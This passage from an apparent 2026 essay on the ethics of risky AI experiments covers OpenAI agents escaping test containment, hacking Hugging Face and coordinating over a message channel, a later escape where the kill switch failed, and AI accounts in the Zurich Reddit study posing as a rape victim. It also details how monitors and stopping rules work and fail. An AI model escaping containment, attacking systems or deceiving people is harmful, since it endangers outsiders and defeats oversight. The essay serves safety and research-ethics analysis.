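By May 2026, nobody should have been confident that the models couldn't attack real systems. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the ExploitGym paper published that month. The two best models had already solved 157 and 120 of the 898 tasks, and the paper described this ability as "no longer a hypothetical capability". OpenAI had helped ExploitGym's creators run its models on the tasks. The important uncertainty was therefore whether the containment would hold.

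Early in May, informed outsiders might well have thought it would. ExploitGym's original setup had also let agents download software from approved sources while blocking the rest of the internet, so a limited connection was not unusual. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators writes that even she had not expected the attack. Under the adapted test, a panel could therefore have approved ExploitGym then, although a careful member might have asked why OpenAI couldn't copy in the necessary software beforehand and cut the connection.

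By the end of May the answer should have been different, because agents had broken the rules by accessing the internet. The panel would have had to weigh continuing against pausing until staff understood how this had happened. A pause would have delayed OpenAI's research, but people outside the company had little to gain from faster results, especially about a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. It is hard to imagine even a reasonable minority of informed outsiders voting to continue.

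The panel would have needed to hear about it, though. The agents' first messages and escapes came during training runs, and the cybersecurity tests used the same internal service. A panel that asked only about ExploitGym could have missed the most important evidence. A panel should therefore ask for reports from every experiment that relies on the same containment.

The decision to resume on 7 July is easier to defend than the decision to carry on in June, because by then staff had taken the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws. But these repairs dealt only with flaws the agents had already found, and the agents had shown that they could find new ones.

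A crude calculation gives an idea of the danger. Containment had failed at least twice in the six weeks before the restart, or about once every three weeks. If failures continued at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next two weeks was

1 − e^(−2/3) ≈ 49%.

Even if the repairs had made failures ten times rarer, the chance would still have been about 6%. In fact, the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

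OpenAI could also have delayed the restart until monitors were running. It already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. The company believes the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Waiting would have been much better for anyone the agents might attack, so the restart fails the adapted test.

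Because customers can use GPT-5.6 Sol, it is fair to argue that the public needs to know quickly how well it can hack, so that companies can prepare their defences. This supports testing that model promptly with the monitors on, but it hardly supports rushing to test a research model that was to stay inside OpenAI.

The leaders who allowed the restart may have been sincerely uncertain about the danger, but this was partly because one team's observations hadn't reached them. They were like doctors who still favour a treatment because they haven't read the trials. That kind of uncertainty can't justify putting strangers at risk, since talking to colleagues might have removed it.

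The harm could also have been much worse. The agents went to Hugging Face because they expected to find useful material there, and nothing in the containment steered them towards a target that could recover. Forlini points out that a later breach could hit a bank or a hospital. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, so reviewers can no longer treat such an escape as a remote possibility.

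### Which safeguards a test has to remove

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. Adding the safeguards that customers' versions have, in the form of instructions and surrounding software, can reduce the rate more than a hundredfold, though OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

OpenAI still had a reason to remove some safeguards. Criminals will try to get round them, and a model that refuses all hacking tasks would get a misleading score, like the 0% in biology.

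But testers don't have to remove every safeguard to measure a model's dangerous abilities. They have to turn off a classifier that blocks hacking requests, because it hides the ability they want to measure. An instruction to stay within the assigned systems may hide very little, because the model can do its task without leaving them. A monitor that alerts staff doesn't prevent the model from doing anything, although a model that detects the monitoring might behave differently. OpenAI ran its tests without any of these protections, though perhaps only the classifiers needed to be off.

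OpenAI could check whether the instruction affects the results by giving a model the same tasks with and without it, in a better-contained environment. If the scores are about the same, testers should keep the instruction. If the scores fall a lot with the instruction, part of the model's success without it may depend on methods that a criminal would use. Testers would then have a reason to run the tests without the instruction too, but only under the strictest containment.

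Even a hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance of breaking out may not be enough when many agents run at once. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of breaking out, at least one almost certainly will. If the safeguards reduce each agent's chance to 0.01%, the chance that at least one gets out is still about 10%. A single breakout may be enough for others to follow, because OpenAI's agents passed their discoveries on to one another. METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents using the message channel.

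OpenAI could also have made the test safer by leaving out the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. ExploitGym's creators suspected that some of these were impossible. They were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the channel, so leaving them out would have removed much of the agents' reason to look for another way to pass. Solving one of them would have been the clearest sign of a new ability, but OpenAI could have saved them for a later test with stronger containment.

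The agents were also more likely to join the channel when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some were allowed to reason far longer than any customer's agents are. Testers could raise this limit in steps, like the dose in a drug's first trial, and read the agents' records before each increase.

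## Trying out autonomous agents among people who have not agreed

OpenAI meant to keep its agents away from everyone outside the company. In other trials, experimenters deliberately put agents among the public to see how the agents deal with people going about their ordinary business. Hardly any of those people have agreed to take part.

### What research rules protect

Research rules normally require **informed consent**. Trott explains the three parts of this requirement in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*. Participants must receive the relevant information, be able to understand it, and decide without undue pressure. These parts come from the Belmont Report, an American statement of research principles from the 1970s.

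The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with people, lets an ethics committee grant a **waiver of consent**, which allows researchers to study people without asking them. The study must be impractical to carry out without the waiver and pose no more than **minimal risk**, meaning harm no more likely or severe than in daily life or a routine check-up. The waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, and researchers should tell them about the study afterwards where appropriate.

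The risks of daily life are an awkward standard for judging an experiment because they change. If a forum is already full of bots and liars, one more bot adds only an everyday risk. As the internet gets worse, this standard allows researchers to do more to its users without their consent.

The rules protect "human subjects", which Health Information & the Law summarizes as people from whom a researcher obtains data by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. In an agent trial, though, researchers study the agent. If the Australian's gym booking had been part of a trial, the person who lost a place on the waiting list would not have been a subject, just as a pedestrian is not a subject when engineers test a car. Nobody at Hugging Face was a subject of OpenAI's tests either.

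A strict committee might count a shopkeeper who answers an agent's emails as a research subject, because the agent interacts with her and the company records what happens. But often no committee has to decide. PolicyRisk's *Common Rule* explains that the policy covers research that the US government conducts or supports, so a startup can fund its own agent trial without this review.

### The Zurich experiment

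These rules fit a study of persuasion much better, because its subjects are the people whose minds might change. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI-written accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The researchers wanted to measure AI's persuasiveness outside the laboratory, where volunteers know they are being watched.

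Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system. The first gave the models only the post. The second also gave them the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. Each version drafted 16 replies, and a model picked the best. A researcher also checked every comment for harmful content.

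The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that had since disappeared, which left 478 results. The version with personal details earned a delta for 18% of its comments, the version without them 17%, and the version trained on the forum's style 9%. Human replies earned one about 3% of the time. Profiling the users, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no clear difference to how often comments earned a delta.

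The comparison with humans is also hard to interpret because the AI accounts used false identities. These included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 archived comments in *How Far Did They Go?* and found that about 43% took on an identity and 65% appealed to personal experience that no AI model has had. An honest person can't invent a background to win an argument, so some of the AI's advantage may have come from false credentials. This matters less if the aim is to learn what a propagandist could do with AI, since a propagandist would lie too.

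The researchers say in their summary that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university's account differs. Ho (2025) reports that the committee reviewed it as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the university as saying that the committee found the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The researchers broke the forum's rule against AI-written comments, and they falsely wrote in their instructions to the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

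Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* adds that the committee saw the plan in April 2024 and that the lead researcher left the university that September, before the study began. The university says the researchers are therefore responsible, which would mean that no institution was responsible for the experiment while it ran.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told its members on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The researchers at first argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules, but later apologised and decided not to publish.

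The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but described the risks as minimal. It may be right that few users came to lasting harm, since anyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView is asking strangers to challenge their opinion. But a rape survivor may have argued with, or confided in, an AI posing as one. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says the fake trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk. The commission also seems to have considered only harm to individuals. Sara Gilbert, research director of a lab at Cornell University, thinks the experiment harmed the forum itself, because members may no longer trust that they are arguing with people.

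### Trials in the open

Anthropic was much more open about its office shop, whose customers were its own staff and knew that an AI ran it. In the first month, Andon Labs played the wholesaler and received the agent's messages, so the agent's mistakes did not reach real suppliers.

Andon Labs gave a later agent much more contact with outsiders. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm that opened in April 2026. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, had a budget of about $21,000 and instructions to make a profit. It hired staff, set up the electricity and ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. A text in the café describes the project to customers, according to The Tico Times (2026).

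The people Mona deals with elsewhere don't see that text. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of what happened to some of them. Mona applied to the police for outdoor seating and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, which the police sent back. After getting an order wrong, it often sent the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison, a software developer, thinks it is unethical to take up people's time like this, and wants a human to approve any action that affects outsiders.

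*Agents of Chaos* is the best documented of these trials because the researchers published the full log of the agents' chat conversations. It also needed outsiders the least, since AI researchers played both the ordinary users and the attackers.

| | Zurich forum test | Anthropic's office shop | Stockholm café | *Agents of Chaos* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could be hurt | Forum users and the forum itself | Mainly Anthropic, by losing money | Baristas, suppliers, officials | Mainly the researchers |
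| Who knew | Only the researchers | The staff who used it | Baristas and customers | The researchers |
| Could the harm be undone? | Some of it, but trust returns slowly | Mostly, with money | Mostly, apart from lost time | Some of it, but not every deleted file |
| Who could stop the agent | The researchers | Whoever approved its purchases | Andon Labs | The researchers |

The Zurich team had the tightest control of the four, because a researcher read every comment, but it still ran the worst trial. Someone who can stop an agent protects outsiders only if they consider the outsiders' interests. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that managers at Andon Labs' San Francisco shop step in only if the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision, so they probably wouldn't step in if it wasted a supplier's morning.

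### Whether experts' uncertainty can replace consent

If informed experts disagree about whether a trial like the café is good for the people it affects, someone who wants to run it might argue that this disagreement makes up for not having asked those people.

A shop can change its opening hours and a council can try out a one-way street without asking everyone, and little would change if everyone had a veto. Such trials seem fair when the harm to each person is small, the people harmed also benefit, and the organisers can reverse the change if people hate it. Experts can check whether a trial meets these conditions. If it does, and they disagree only about whether it is worth the effort, calling it exploitative would be an exaggeration.

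A strict rule of consent would also leave some of the same people exposed to agents in ordinary use, like the one that tampered with the gym's waiting list. Andon Labs aims to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). That is a good reason to run trials that are no riskier than the agents people already use, but a poor one to try out more dangerous agents.

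*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) is about as mild as an experiment without consent can be. The researchers gave awards to Reddit users from two accounts, one of which openly said it was a bot, and didn't ask permission because they wanted realistic reactions. An unexpected award hurts almost nobody. Their plan for telling recipients afterward is weaker. They will put up one public post when the study comes out instead of sending private messages, because they think recipients would no longer remember the award. Most recipients will probably never see the post, so they won't have the chance to withdraw their data that Hurst considers essential.

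Small harms also add up across trials. A bakery owner will barely notice if one company's agent takes up ten minutes of her week, but if fifty companies run similar trials, she loses more than eight hours a week, even though each panel of experts approved only a trivial nuisance.

The deeper objection is that the experts are risking other people's interests. Consent lets people refuse bad bargains, but it also leaves the decision with the person whose life is affected. Experts can help to spot a bad bargain, but they have no special authority over how a baker spends her morning or whether a rape survivor debates with a machine. If ten experts had split five to five on whether AI could out-argue the forum's users, the Zurich experiment would have been well worth running as science, but it would have deceived the users just as much.

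Medicine doesn't normally accept equipoise as a substitute for consent either. However divided the experts are, a competent adult still has to agree to join the trial. The nearest thing to an exception is emergency research, where US rules let researchers enrol patients who can't consent, such as those unconscious after a cardiac arrest, provided that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the trial might benefit the patients directly. Expert uncertainty is a large part of the justification there, but these patients also can't answer, need some treatment at once and may get the better one. The Swedish police could have given or refused consent, and they gained nothing from Mona's drawing.

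So expert uncertainty can excuse not asking for consent when asking is impractical and the harm is small, shared and reversible, but not when someone could lose their job, savings or health. Veatch thinks the participant's consent is what justifies a trial, so he would presumably allow even less, but it is hard to see how anyone could then try out an agent in a public place.

### Asking someone who can speak for them

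An experimenter can ask someone who represents the people affected, as a middle course between asking everyone and asking only experts. Hurst says that researchers who work in a community need the consent of its authorities. The rule was originally meant for rural communities, but it also applies to schools, and she thinks the Zurich researchers should have sought the consent of the forum's moderators. The US rules on emergency research similarly require researchers to consult the community beforehand.

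Asking the moderators first would have dealt with the Zurich team's main excuse, that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible, because moderators could have kept the study secret. They also know what their members object to, and it's hard to imagine them accepting the fake rape victim. They told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. A commenter on that report suggested also asking members whether they would accept deceptive research of this kind, without telling them when it would happen. The commenter suspected that most would say no, and that possibility is a reason to ask them.

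However, moderators are unelected volunteers, and a member might reasonably deny that they can agree on her behalf. A sensible compromise is to let a representative's refusal stop a trial, but let their agreement cover only small and reversible harms.

Finding a representative for everyone an agent might affect is harder. A forum has moderators, but nobody can say in advance whom an agent with an email account and a company card will contact. Experimenters can solve much of this problem by limiting whom the agent can contact without approval. In Stockholm, Andon Labs could have had a person read each message to an outsider before it was sent. Staff would still have learned that Mona draws streets it has never seen, and the police wouldn't have had to review the drawing. The company would have lost some information about how outsiders respond, and the agent would have been a little less autonomous.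 But suppliers would have been better off, and the company would have learned nearly as much. The café as Andon Labs ran it therefore fails the adapted equipoise test on this point.

Approval at the start isn't enough either. Hurst admits that if she had been on the ethics committee, she might not have foreseen that the AI would pretend to be a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. The moderators might not have either, but if they had known which accounts to watch, they could have ended the experiment at the first such comment instead of hearing about it after four months.

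## Training runs whose result cannot be predicted

Andon Labs could have limited whom its café agent contacted because it already had the agent. A developer planning a training run can't test the resulting model because it doesn't exist yet. Evidence about the model's danger has to come from weaker models, forecasts based on them, and checks during the run.

The run can also do harm before it is finished. In the first stage of training, a model only learns to predict text. In **reinforcement learning**, the developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts and strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Many of these tasks now involve running code and using tools, so the model acts on real computers before its training is finished. A committee therefore has to judge what the model may do during the run and what the finished model could do afterwards.

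### What smaller models can show

Suppose breaking into a company's network takes 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step with probability s, independently of the others, it succeeds at the task with probability s²⁰. Here are some invented models of increasing size.

| Model | Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 0.08% |
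| Medium | 80% | 1.2% |
| Large | 90% | 12% |
| Planned | 95% | 36% |

Testers who gave the small model 100 attempts at the whole task would probably see no successes, and might conclude that the danger was remote. If they scored each step separately, they would see steady improvement from one model to the next and could make a much better forecast, though still a rough one. If the planned model completed 98% of the steps instead of 95%, its break-in would succeed 67% of the time, nearly twice as often as they expected. Testers also can't learn from small models how a larger one will behave once it can detect that it is being tested.

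*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to use such evidence. Its authors included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Before a large run, a developer would study its earlier models and small experimental ones, forecast the planned model's test results and assess the risk. During the run, it would test the model at regular intervals. If the results were worrying enough, it would delay or pause the run and find out why. It could then change the training or settle for a smaller model. The paper warns against changes that improve the test scores without fixing the cause.

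They also advise developers to have other work ready for the chips that a pause would leave idle, and not to promise customers or investors a release date. A manager is more likely to order a pause if it doesn't waste a month of computing or break a promise.

Companies soon adopted parts of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early company policies that included tests during training and conditions for halting development. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled.

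In their 2023 proposal, Shevlane and colleagues expected a model's exposure to the outside world to increase greatly when the developer released it. Agents have since reached the outside world on their own during training, so OpenAI now goes further than the proposal by monitoring what they do throughout a run as well as testing them. Shevlane and colleagues also suggested that an outside auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve a risky run, but OpenAI's own leaders still decide. A rule for large runs would also miss some of the danger, because OpenAI can sometimes improve a model without a major new training run.

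### Two pauses at OpenAI

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a broad goal.

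OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development for a model at the higher "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements.

OpenAI restricted the work on Astra because Astra might be Critical, without waiting for proof. That seems right when the harm could fall on people outside the company.

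On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while staff strengthened containment and extended monitoring. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never paused parts of its development over safety concerns before. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold so that the company could learn from smaller-scale training how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

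Holding back the largest run is easy to defend under the adapted equipoise test. As long as smaller runs can provide useful evidence at less risk, hardly any informed outsider would think that starting the largest one immediately is better for the people it might harm. But OpenAI did not announce how much evidence it would need before starting that run, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company later kept to its own standard.

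OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On 20 September, a research agent that was supposed to be offline reached the internet during a search task and sent queries to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its new safeguards in August. The agent ran for two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), and *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

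OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition is weak because nobody can check whether the company is confident enough, and OpenAI was presumably confident when it resumed in August too. The technical report that Kahn quotes has a better condition, which other people can check. Staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and then carry out more simulated attacks on the system.

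A few days before the pause ended, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A developer may want a training run to produce persistence, since customers like an agent that finishes a long job, but a persistent agent may also keep looking for a way round a barrier.

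### How a false assumption undoes a justification

OpenAI admitted that the September incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". Any argument that the agent's tests were safe because it was offline would have rested on a false premise, and so would have given no reason to think the tests were safe, even if the rest of the reasoning was flawless. The formula for flawed safety arguments allows for this kind of failure.

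A false assumption does more damage when several safeguards depend on it. If everyone believes that an agent can't get online, a slow shutdown seems good enough, and staff have little reason to practise responding to an escape. The safeguards then tend to fail together. Suppose containment and the kill switch each fail in one run in 20. If the failures are independent, both happen in one run in 400. But if the switch fails half the time when an agent has escaped, perhaps because nobody tested it in that situation, both happen in one run in 40. A developer that multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate the chance of both failing by a factor of ten.

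The harm in September seems to have been slight, but an agent with worse aims could have done much more harm in two and a half hours. The incident should still count against the argument for safety, just as a near miss between two aircraft counts against the air traffic rules that allowed it.

A committee can ask the developer to list its assumptions, say how staff would notice if each one were false, and stop the run if any of them fails. To check that agents are offline, staff can repeatedly try to break out of the network themselves and monitor it for outgoing traffic. The argument that the run is safe shouldn't rely much on assumptions that nobody can test, such as the belief that the model has no wish to escape.

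### OpenAI's rules for continuing a run

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They call for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before staff continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied.

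*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system, but during a training run there is no finished system to deploy. An engineer writing a safety case for an aircraft can work from its design, whereas a safety case for a training run has to cover a model that will change every day, so a sound argument can be out of date within days.

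According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, the guidelines require documentation of how the training discourages misconduct, how the containment works and how staff monitor the run. Staff should look for and fix tasks that a model can pass by cheating, since training on them rewards cheating. They should also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour, and keep tamper-proof records of its actions.

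Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, staff must start carrying out their prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

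This plan and the dissent report are the best parts of the guidelines, because they would help with a false assumption both before and after a run begins. Each reviewer also has a veto, so one worried leader can stop a run. But all of these reviewers work for OpenAI, so the guidelines still need outside review, which a later section considers. The guidelines also set no figure for acceptable risk, so a leader can approve a careful safety case for a run that is much too dangerous.

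OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's controls at each stage from research to public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop any job through a central system. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that a model's output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts if the central system breaks down.

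The 35 seconds and the two and a half hours don't measure the same thing, because the 35 seconds start only when someone has decided to stop the job. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of picking up worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or they must pause the activity. An agent could therefore have about an hour before the 35 seconds began. The automatic stop is more valuable because it removes most of this delay for the most obvious kind of escape.

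The monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the monitored activity. That is a small expense for an experiment that could hurt strangers, and a developer that rejects it as too expensive is in effect asking those strangers to accept the risk instead.

### Whether rivals' plans justify a run

Developers often defend a dangerous run by saying that a competitor will do it anyway. An earlier section showed that the second run adds its own risk to the first, so the developer has to show that its run makes the competitor's less likely or less dangerous.

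If the developer's run and the rival's run each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the developer's run would have to eliminate the rival's risk to leave the total unchanged. A careful developer whose rival is equally careful therefore can't use this argument. If the rival is reckless and its run has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the developer's run would have to lower that to about 4% to keep the total at 5%. This could happen if the developer discovered a safety method that the rival copied. But competition may also make the rival hurry. If that raises the rival's risk to 6%, the two runs together have about a 7% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 5% if the developer had stayed out.

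The argument also assumes that a pause wouldn't influence the rival. OpenAI's first pause gives little reason to hope that it would. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't follow and said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misconduct that might require a pause. This reassurance was not very convincing, because every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents. The companies signed a joint letter in favour of "pacing" AI development, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped.

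Anthropic had already changed its position in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its rivals did. This change makes some sense for indefinite pauses, because nobody is safer if a careful company stops for good and a careless one takes its place. But most of the pauses at issue are much shorter. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. A company that finds its containment broken can fix it and carry on, and a rival seems unlikely to gain a decisive lead in that time. Anthropic could also have addressed the worry about stopping alone by promising to pause whenever its main rivals did.

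Governments make a national version of the argument. Condon quotes President Trump as saying that the US is not going to be "putting on brakes". He said that others want to stop American progress because the US is "leading China by a lot", and that it will keep its lead. But if the lead is that large, the US can spend a few weeks repairing its safeguards and still be ahead.

### Thresholds shared between companies

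Companies that won't pause alone may agree to pause together. OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rivals at a staff meeting in September, according to Siddiqui. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people, becomes relative to humans. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

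Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company wants to measure progress by **perplexity**, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. To calculate it, testers multiply together the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next, take the nth root, where n is the number of words, and divide 1 by the result. If a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

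Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't depend on which tasks a tester thinks of. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and OpenAI's agents escaped while using tools, not while predicting text. Companies normally want their models to look capable, but under this scheme a company close to a threshold would have a reason to cheat by making its model predict badly, which is easy to do. Outsiders would therefore have to run the test, along with separate tests for dangerous abilities.

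Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, because a limit that has no number and can be loosened is not a risk ceiling. The second principle is still worth keeping because it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to go further.

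How much the missing enforcement matters depends on what companies want. Suppose each of two companies values a joint pause at 3, both racing at 1, and pausing alone at 0. If racing alone is worth only 2, each prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to do so, and reliable measurements may be enough to keep both in the agreement. If racing alone is worth 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to pause is worthless unless someone can detect and punish cheating.

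With this much money at stake, the second case seems more likely. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* partly accepts this, since it calls for governments to change companies' incentives and help monitor them. Until governments do, a shared threshold is a useful addition to each company's own stopping rule but can't replace it.

### Writing a stopping rule

A stopping rule for a training run has to specify what staff will measure and how often, which results will stop the run, and what would allow it to restart. It also has to specify who or what stops the run, how quickly, and which other work stops with it. The developer should settle all of this before the run begins.

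Suppose outside experts want a planned 60-day reinforcement learning run to stop before the model can break into a well-defended test network in 20% of its attempts. The model's success rate starts close to zero, and smaller runs suggest that the rate at most doubles every five days. Staff therefore test the model every five days, with 200 attempts each time.

If the rate at most doubles between tests, at least one test will take place while the true rate is between 10% and 20%, and the rule has to stop the run then. If the threshold is 12 successes out of 200, a model with a true rate of 10% would be missed less than 2% of the time. With a threshold of 20 successes, which is 10% of 200, the same model would be missed nearly half the time by chance. The lower threshold does cause occasional false alarms, since a model with a true rate of only 3% would also stop the run in about 2% of tests.

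All this depends on the forecast from the smaller runs. If the success rate can quadruple in five days, it could be 5% at one test, where the rule would miss it about 70% of the time, and 20% at the next. The developer therefore needs a second trigger that stops the run when the success rate rises faster than forecast, even if it is still low. For example, a jump from 2 successes to 10 would stop the run because it suggests the forecast was wrong.

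| Part of the rule | In this example |
|---|---|
| Measurement | 200 attempts every five days, and constant monitoring of the network |
| Triggers | 12 successes, a rise faster than forecast, or any contact with the internet |
| Who stops the run | An automatic system, which the training team cannot overrule |
| Speed | Within a minute of the trigger, by a mechanism that staff tested before the run |
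| What else stops | Every run that relies on the same containment, if the containment failed |
| The model itself | Staff lock away all saved copies |
| Restart | Staff explain the result, show in a smaller run that their remedy works, and get approval from people outside the team |

The triggers require different amounts of evidence. Staff need many attempts to estimate a success rate, but a single contact with the internet shows that the containment has failed, so they should not wait for a second.

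The developer may be tempted to change the rule when it takes effect. Halfway through the run, the team will have spent a lot of money, and a limit of 12 successes in 200 will look very cautious to people who want to see what the finished model can do. They may be right, but they can argue for a different limit before the next run, when they don't yet know the results and so can't choose a limit to fit them.

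## Why those who propose an experiment tend to underrate its dangers

A team halfway through an expensive training run has an obvious motive for finding its limits too strict. But people can underrate an experiment's danger before they have spent anything on it, for reasons that call for different remedies. Their judgement may be biased, they may gain from going ahead, or everyone who saw the danger may have decided against the experiment, leaving only optimists to propose it.

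### Optimism about one's own trials

Before a large drug trial, investigators write down how much better they expect the new treatment to be, because this determines how many patients they need. In 359 late-stage cancer trials run by cooperative groups of the US National Cancer Institute, investigators consistently overestimated the benefit, and the effect matched their expectations in only 17% of the trials. Where the trial gave a clear answer, they were typically off by a factor of 1.34. A drug they expected to cut the death rate by 40%, for example, would have cut it by about 20%. In the inconclusive trials the typical factor was 1.86, and the same drug would have done somewhat worse than the old treatment.

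The effect a team says it expects isn't always a sincere forecast, though. Small effects take more patients to detect, so a team that can recruit only 200 may state an effect large enough to detect with 200. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* reports that four in five heart trials overestimated the effect, but argues that some overestimation is inevitable. Researchers run such trials to show that a new treatment is better, while equipoise requires real doubt about whether it is.

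Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, avoided this problem by asking investigators directly. They emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials and asked for the probabilities that their trial would succeed (a statistically significant result in favour of the new treatment), would recruit as many patients as planned and would finish on time. They got 740 replies and later checked the forecasts against every outcome they could find.

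| Forecast | Trials checked | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment succeeds | 104 | 60% | 43% |
| The trial recruits enough patients | 281 | 79% | 43% |
| The trial finishes on time | 536 | 72% | 13% |

Each score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The investigators also scored 0.25 on whether the treatment would succeed, but 0.38 on recruitment and 0.52 on timing.

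They were therefore worst at predicting whether their own plans would work. A developer who claims that its containment will hold is also predicting whether its own plan will work, so the figures on recruitment and timing may be the most relevant to AI.
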